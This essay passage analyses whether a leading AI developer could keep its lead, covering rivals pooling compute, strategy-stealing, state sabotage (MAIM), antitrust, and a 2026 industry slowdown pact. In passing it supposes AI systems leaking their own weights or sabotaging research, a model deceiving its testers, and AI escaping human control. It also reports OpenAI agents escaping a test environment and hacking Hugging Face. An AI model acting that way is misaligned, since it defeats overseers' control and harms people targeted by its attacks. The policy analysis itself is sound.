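Trade limits how far a leader can outgrow its partners, because they gain too. Suppose trade adds $1 trillion a year to the leader's income and $1 trillion to the combined income of the rest of the world. If the leader starts with $1 trillion and the rest of the world with $99 trillion, the leader's income doubles while the rest grows by 1%. Once each side has $50 trillion, the same trade makes both grow by 2%.

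If the leader has no competitors, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade, so an even split is unlikely. Foreign governments could recover some of the money by taxing production on their soil. But they would still need something useful to buy with it, and the leader might not sell its best AI or robots at any price. Trade would therefore probably make other countries richer, but it gives little reason to expect them to catch up within months.

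Followers could catch up faster by pooling their compute. If the leader has 30% of the world's AI compute and three followers have 20%, 15% and 15%, the followers together have two-thirds more than the leader. Suppose the leader's software is eight times better and doubles every month, and r is 1. If research speed is proportional to compute, the alliance catches up in four and a half months. If doubling compute raises useful output by only 50%, as Davidson and Houlden assume for researchers, catching up takes between eight and nine months.

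The followers would first have to share their secrets, agree on who would own the result and find out whether competition law allowed their alliance. The leader could break up the alliance by offering one member access to a better model. Companies that have spent years competing for the same engineers may not manage this in a few months unless a government forces them to.

### Copying the leader's strategy

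A follower may not need to work out how to gain power if it can imitate someone who has. In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it and use it first. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied this idea to AI. He assumed that people with AI that works for them could do whatever an AI with bad goals and similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-run future. If that is right, a group that starts with 10% of the world's resources should end up with roughly 10% of the influence.

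This assumption protects the shares people already have. It does little for a follower whose AI is a thousand times worse, because knowing the leader's plan doesn't help someone who can't carry it out.

Christiano also listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail even between equals. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the post, groups together several that favour goals that are simple and easy to check. A company that wants only a larger bank balance can see whether its AI is delivering one, but a democracy that wants its citizens to live well will find its goal harder to measure, and so will have more trouble training AI, designing institutions and forming alliances around it. People also have to stay alive to decide what they want, which gives an opponent something to attack.

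Threats are another problem. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, another comment on the post, two players take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that the presser wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both losing at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

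B will press if it gets the chance, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders immediately. B wins everything because it cares less about disaster, even though it has the same options as A and moves second. A cautious developer in a race with a reckless one could be in A's position. If A disliked B's victory slightly more, valuing it at less than 1.8, A would press the button and accept the 40% risk of disaster.

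### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, other states will wreck the project. They might begin by spying on the developer, then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's power and cooling, and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader couldn't easily protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

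Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Everybody can recognise a nuclear launch, but the leader in AI could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. China's leaders might also prefer American dominance to attacking an American data centre, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

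*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes drawing a definite red line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. It also points out that MAIM relies on striking first, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker or hit back. This answers the comparison with nuclear retaliation well, but it makes secrecy a bigger problem, because a state has to know what is happening inside someone else's data centre to strike first, but not to retaliate after being hit.

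A foreign government also has to notice the leader's progress in time to act. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections. In the timeline above, the leader needs about eight months to reach the limit of its software, which is long enough for a foreign government to launch a cyberattack if it notices at the start.

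Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat gives a leader little reason to stop, since it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would at least have to spend money on defence, which would slow it down. They partly concede the point, because MAIM may then only delay the leader. But a delay could be enough to restore competition. If a follower is three months behind, an attack that delays the leader by three months will bring them level.

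Stronger defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if better security rules out covert sabotage, only missiles will be left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that states might fear losing their nuclear deterrent to AI that can find submarines or shoot down every missile. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even systems designed by a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race and still be safe from conquest. But even a groundless fear of losing the deterrent could make leaders quicker to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

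Some RAND researchers propose preparing to survive a rival's lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries also compete over how well they cope with AI's accidents and disruption, so a country that falls behind at first could pull ahead later. Jackson makes this claim for "plausible intermediate scenarios". That limit is important because a well-prepared country might cope with a rival whose AI is twice as good, but might not cope with one whose AI is a thousand times better.

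All of these are policies for states. No foreign government is likely to attack Anthropic's data centres so that OpenAI can catch up.

### Division inside the leader

A leading country may fail to protect its lead because its people disagree about whether it should. According to Forethought's essay, many Americans, not only companies with foreign customers, would likely object to cutting other democracies off from trade. A company is usually easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse deals that would help its rivals.

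Replacing staff with AI would make a company even more united. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of leaking an important secret, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If 100 copies of one model all behave alike, that chance stays at 2%.

The commenter on LessWrong thinks a leader could easily prevent its AI systems from leaking, but this assumes that the systems obey the leader. Systems with aims of their own might send their weights to a rival, sabotage the leader's research or offer to work for someone else. They could do this in hours, and because copies behave alike, the leader might lose all of them at once. An outsider can't plan on this, though, and has no reason to think disloyal systems would be more loyal to the rival that received them.

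### Cheaper entry

Capable AI could make it much cheaper to build more AI. The computation needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. If AI made that progress eight times as fast, the cost would fall by a factor of 3⁸, or about 6,600, in a year. Newcomers who could learn the methods could then spend about $150,000 to train a model that would have cost $1 billion a year earlier.

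Newcomers also wouldn't need to hire scarce researchers if they could download AI that did the same work. A country with plenty of chips but few experts could start competing within weeks of the AI's release.

Even if entry became cheaper, the frontier would move just as fast, so the best models would remain expensive to match. Cheaper entry would protect customers from high prices for ordinary work, but it would threaten the leader only if the extra ability of the newest systems stopped mattering or everybody reached the limits of software.

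### How a brief lead could become permanent

The slower forces depend on the leader leaving its followers alone. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) suggested that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent anyone else from catching up. A singleton, as he defines it, can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. If surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, it might last forever.

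Badly run countries today face pressures that a bad singleton would not. A neighbour may overtake or invade them, their citizens can emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere that works better. Bostrom notes that these pressures disappear when no society exists outside the singleton. He also sees advantages in a good singleton, which could prevent arms races.

Stopping every rival would be much easier than conquering the world. Frontier AI depends on fairly few enormous data centres, and the case for MAIM is that these are easy to sabotage. The leader could sabotage them too, with better hackers than anyone else. Six weeks with a thousandfold advantage might be enough to spoil every rival's training runs and keep spoiling them. Openly attacking a nuclear power would risk war, but a rival might mistake a careful attack for ordinary technical faults.

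Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised into ever larger groups, from hunting bands to nation states. That trend is weak evidence, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now. The danger from a large technological lead doesn't depend on it.

The table ranks the forces by how soon they could work against a leader that is trying to stay ahead. Most of the timings are rough guesses.

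| Force | How soon it could work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of electricity or rented chips | Hours to days | The leader owns its supply, or the public depends on its AI |
| Sabotage by another state | Days to weeks after it notices | Secrecy, strong defences or fear of war |
| Division inside the leader | At any time, or never | Obedient AI |
| Followers pooling compute | 4 to 9 months, plus negotiations | Mistrust, or a better offer from the leader |
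| Limits of software | About a year to several years | Better or more plentiful chips for the leader |
| Cheaper entry | About a year for older abilities | A frontier that keeps moving |
| Bargaining over new chip machines | A year or more | No second buyer |
| Gains from trade | Years | Monopoly prices, or a refusal to sell |

The table omits copying strategies because copying can preserve a follower's share of power but can't restore a share it has already lost. It also omits slow experiments, which delay the leader without helping anyone catch up. The first two forces are fast enough to matter in a rapid takeoff, but both require a government or a supplier to notice the danger and accept the downsides of acting. The limits of software apply without anyone deciding to act, but they may come too late.

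### Competition without human control

Even if several developers are evenly matched, people may not control their AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could lead people to give up that control voluntarily. A company that lets AI make its decisions moves faster than one that waits for human managers, so the others have to follow. Armies face the same pressure. Each step saves time or money, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country undefended.

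Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might come to rule over states. Having several such systems might prevent any one of them from ruling alone, but it wouldn't give people a way to overrule them. A new competitor could make matters worse by giving other developers another reason to hurry. Slowing all developers down together would ease that pressure, as long as none could secretly carry on.

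## Should governments try to keep several developers at the frontier?

Governments should probably try to keep several developers at the frontier, because a company with no close rival would be very hard to control. But close rivals have little time to make their systems safe, so governments would also need safety rules that bind all of them. Some ways of restraining companies are themselves dangerous, because they give one head of government control of the most capable AI.

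### What a lead is good for

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model has been deceiving the people who test it. If the developer is seven months ahead of its nearest rival, it can stop for up to seven months to fix the problem and still be in front, but with a one-month lead it has a month at most. Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less slack for this kind of work.

The lead that gives a company time for safety work also gives it power, because a lead of several months can become an enormous capability gap once AI speeds up research. A company that used its whole lead for safety work would end up level with its rival, which would be good for everyone else. But the company has to choose to do this, and the further ahead it gets, the harder it is for a government to require it.

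More developers also mean more chances of disaster. If each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one of four would do so would be about 19%. The real increase should be smaller, because developers train their models in similar ways and would tend to make the same mistakes. A lone developer might also be more careless, since no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose it.

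Keeping several companies level would be difficult in any case, as Cotra points out. If software doubled every month, a government would have to keep the leaders within a month of each other to keep them within a factor of 2. Preventing very large gaps is a more realistic goal.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging them would probably do more harm than good, but that the question is very uncertain.

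The best argument for merging Western companies is that it could end the race between them and lengthen their lead over China. Suppose three equal companies pooled their compute, and each doubling of compute raised useful output by 50%. The merged project would work about 1.9 times as fast as each company did before. If China started seven months behind and kept its old pace, it would be almost 18 months behind after a year. The project could then pause for a long time and still be ahead. It would also have fewer security systems to defend and more help from government security services.

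Forethought doubts that merging developers into one project would go so smoothly. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the project's models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. A large project could also be bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to order a pause when one was most needed.

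The main argument against merging developers into a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, and few outsiders would be skilled enough to find a secret loyalty trained into them. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since they would have to share one president's attention. Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a government could repeal that requirement, so it would be less secure than the pressure on competing companies to sell in order to survive.

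Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 50% would have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for time, provided that merging did gain time. Forethought also thought that governments could regulate the race between Western companies, and that competition would sometimes reward safety. The companies' pleas for a slowdown in 2026 suggest that competition was not rewarding safety enough. That strengthens the case for common safety rules, but a merger would be a drastic way to get them.

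### Merger control and cloud partnerships

Competition authorities can stop a leading developer from buying a close rival. This power would matter most in a bust, when cash-rich companies could buy failing ones. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a deal is harmful if it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so a developer with 30% of sales that bought one with 5% would add 300 points. Buying a laboratory with 0.5% of sales and an exceptionally capable unreleased model would add only 30. Regulators could still object on other grounds, but they would have to know about the model.

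Merger control also does nothing about a developer that pulls ahead through its own research, and it has had little effect on the partnerships between developers and cloud companies. In 2024 and 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive information about developers and make it harder for those developers to change cloud provider.

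European authorities have been more active on big technology companies' other products. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the agency consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. That December the Commission opened investigations into Meta's limits on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' content for AI. These cases help smaller developers rent computers and reach customers, but they do little to narrow a gap in capability.

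Stricter rules on partnerships could ban exclusive contracts, keep customers' data away from a cloud company's own AI team, or bar investors from owning part of two competing developers. The last rule would force Amazon to sell its stake in either OpenAI or Anthropic. Banning cloud companies from investing in developers would probably backfire, since OpenAI and Anthropic used such investments to overtake Google. Rules on exclusivity and data would do less harm, because newcomers could still accept cloud companies' investments.

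### Utility rules and public options

Narechania and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, want governments to act before a monopoly forms and becomes strong enough to resist regulation. They propose several remedies, which Goldstein and Salib summarise and mostly reject. Governments could regulate AI companies' prices and products as they do for utilities, finance new competitors, or create a state-run developer (a "public option"). They could also require "cooperative governance", under which a company's profits go to its users instead of its shareholders.

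Utility regulators accept a single supplier and limit what it can charge. This works tolerably well for water, because everybody knows what good water is. Goldstein and Salib object that nobody can predict which AI research will succeed, so the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. Anthropic spends more on research compute than on serving customers, and many experiments fail. A regulator setting its prices would have to decide which of its experiments customers should pay for.

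Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful because it pays for innovation. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near this point, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper followers a few months behind. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they suggest the best policy for now might be to do nothing.

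This is a good argument against price controls, but it fits badly with a scenario elsewhere in the same essay. In that scenario, four developers in 2045 each have revenue of $10 trillion and profits of about 1%, because competition has pushed prices down almost to running costs. Each would have about $100 billion a year above its running costs to pay for research, or 1% of revenue, whereas Anthropic spent more than a quarter of its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026. Either research would become a much smaller part of the business, or these companies would need more market power than the scenario allows.

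Goldstein and Salib also assume that faster innovation is good. In a footnote, they say they are sympathetic to the view that slower progress might give society time to reduce existential risks, but they treat this as a separate question from market power. The two can't be entirely separate, because the competition that produces the most innovation may also leave the least time for safety. If a lead can reinforce itself, waiting to intervene is also risky, because Sytsma's simulations suggest that late intervention would rarely work.

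Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government-run AI developer would do much good either. Private investors already supply enormous sums, and a state developer would have to compete for engineers to whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. They would support one with a specific goal that the market neglects. One such goal could be to give the government its own experts and a model it fully controls. At recent rates of progress, a public developer that stayed a year behind the frontier could save almost nine-tenths of the cost of a frontier training run. It could test companies' claims and train inspectors, though a year-old model would be little use against a leader whose software became twice as good every month.

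### Making leaders share their best models

Cotra would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone who wants to buy it. A leading company could then no longer speed up its research with AI that its rivals lack.

Cotra's rule is hard to apply to models that are dangerous to sell. Under it, Anthropic would have had to offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, despite its hacking ability, or stop its own staff from using it. Stopping internal use might sometimes be good, since a company could not use a model to build the next one until the model was safe enough to sell. But it would also stop the company from using the model to repair software. A milder rule could let a company use a model internally if it also offered the model to vetted buyers, including rival developers and government testers.

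A company could also obey the rule in name only. It might charge a million dollars a task, or offer customers a few hours of capacity a day while running the model constantly for itself. The rule would therefore need to limit prices and guarantee some capacity. Cotra says a third party would have to check compliance, which means letting inspectors see what runs in the company's data centres.

Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to provide cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. If compute and software efficiency each triple every year, a tenfold difference is roughly a year's progress, so selling those weights would hardly help followers who are only six to eight months behind. But if progress became eight times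 as fast, a tenfold gap would open in about seven weeks. Such a limit is attractive because it controls the capability gap directly, however fast AI is improving. Its main drawbacks are that thieves would have more companies to steal weights from, and that the leader would gain less from an expensive training run.

Cotra's other proposal is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Even if a company were far ahead, its chief executive then couldn't use its AI to break into the army's computers. This is more useful than sharing if a large gap opens anyway. But it only works if developers can reliably train models to obey the law and inspectors can confirm that they have. It also wouldn't prevent a company from gaining influence through legal means such as lobbying, and it offers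 little protection from a ruler who can rewrite the law.

### Should rivals be free to slow down together?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company fears that its rivals will take advantage if it slows down alone.

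An agreement could solve this problem, but the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and that, according to OpenAI's policy chief, its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. It also reports that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for triple damages. Their complaint uses the executives' public statements as evidence of an agreement, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include paid subscribers.

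In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the technology critic Doctorow (2026) argues that the companies mainly want relief from competing with each other. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so every developer must keep paying for better models just to keep its customers. A pact not to compete would end this expense. Doctorow also says that the companies lose money on every use. Anthropic's accounts contradict this, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If Anthropic alone cut its research compute by a third, it would save about $3 billion a year but probably lose customers. If its rivals made the same cut, it could save the money and keep its customers.

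A sincere safety agreement and a cartel could therefore look much the same from outside. Doctorow notes that a pact would leave the field open to Chinese open-weight models. This limits the harm a cartel could do, because customers would have an alternative within a year, but it also limits how much time an honest agreement could gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve that lead.

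American officials have been unsympathetic to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks the regulations would keep out new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, rejects self-regulation and wants Congress to act (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose structured safety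 talks instead.

Most forms of safety cooperation don't require companies to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling, and warns that fear of competition law may deter even beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs its effects on competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing law already allows more cooperation than the argument about a waiver suggests.

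A joint slowdown is much harder to defend. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept that competition itself was the problem. One of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted the agencies to give guidance or answer companies' requests for advice. That would help with joint testing, but consumers could still sue even if the Justice Department wrote that it didn't intend to.

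Companies should have clear permission to test each other's models and share warnings, but they shouldn't decide among themselves how fast to improve their products. A government could set a common limit for all of them, including those that would refuse to join a pact. Felstead (2026) discusses Anthropic's earlier idea of a coordinated and verified pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Verification matters for a government limit too, because without it the most honest developer would slow down the most.

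### When the government gains the power

A government that decides which models companies may release can change who leads the industry. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but calls the result a licensing system in practice.

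Early access lets officials prepare for a model's hacking abilities before criminals can use them, and makes the government less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That criticism would be reasonable if testing were expensive. A $50 million test would cost less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on research compute in a year, but ten times what DeepSeek spent on V3's final training run.

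Discretion over releases also gives the government power over companies. The industry's leader has sometimes changed within two weeks, so delaying only one company by 30 days could decide who is ahead. A president could reward a loyal company with quick approval and make a critical one wait. Outsiders would struggle to notice, especially as the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information. And if a company can keep using a model that it can't release, its rivals and the public fall further behind its staff, which is the opposite of what Cotra wants. Published criteria, equal deadlines and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder, though they would also slow the government in an emergency.

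Nationalisation would go further. A reader of Cotra's essay thinks that partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch deciding what AI systems should aim for and when to release them, is more likely than a company overpowering the state. The company could no longer threaten the government, but a president could gain a workforce of AI systems that followed any order, and the officials who now refuse illegal orders would matter less. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could effectively become a world government. If one state owned that project, whoever controlled the state could also gain power over other countries.

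Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an alternative in which several governments run a project together. No single leader would control it, and the members would have less reason to race one another. But negotiations could take longer than the leading company's head start, and the country with the most chips would have the least reason to share control. The project might also depend on data centres in one country, whose government could seize them.
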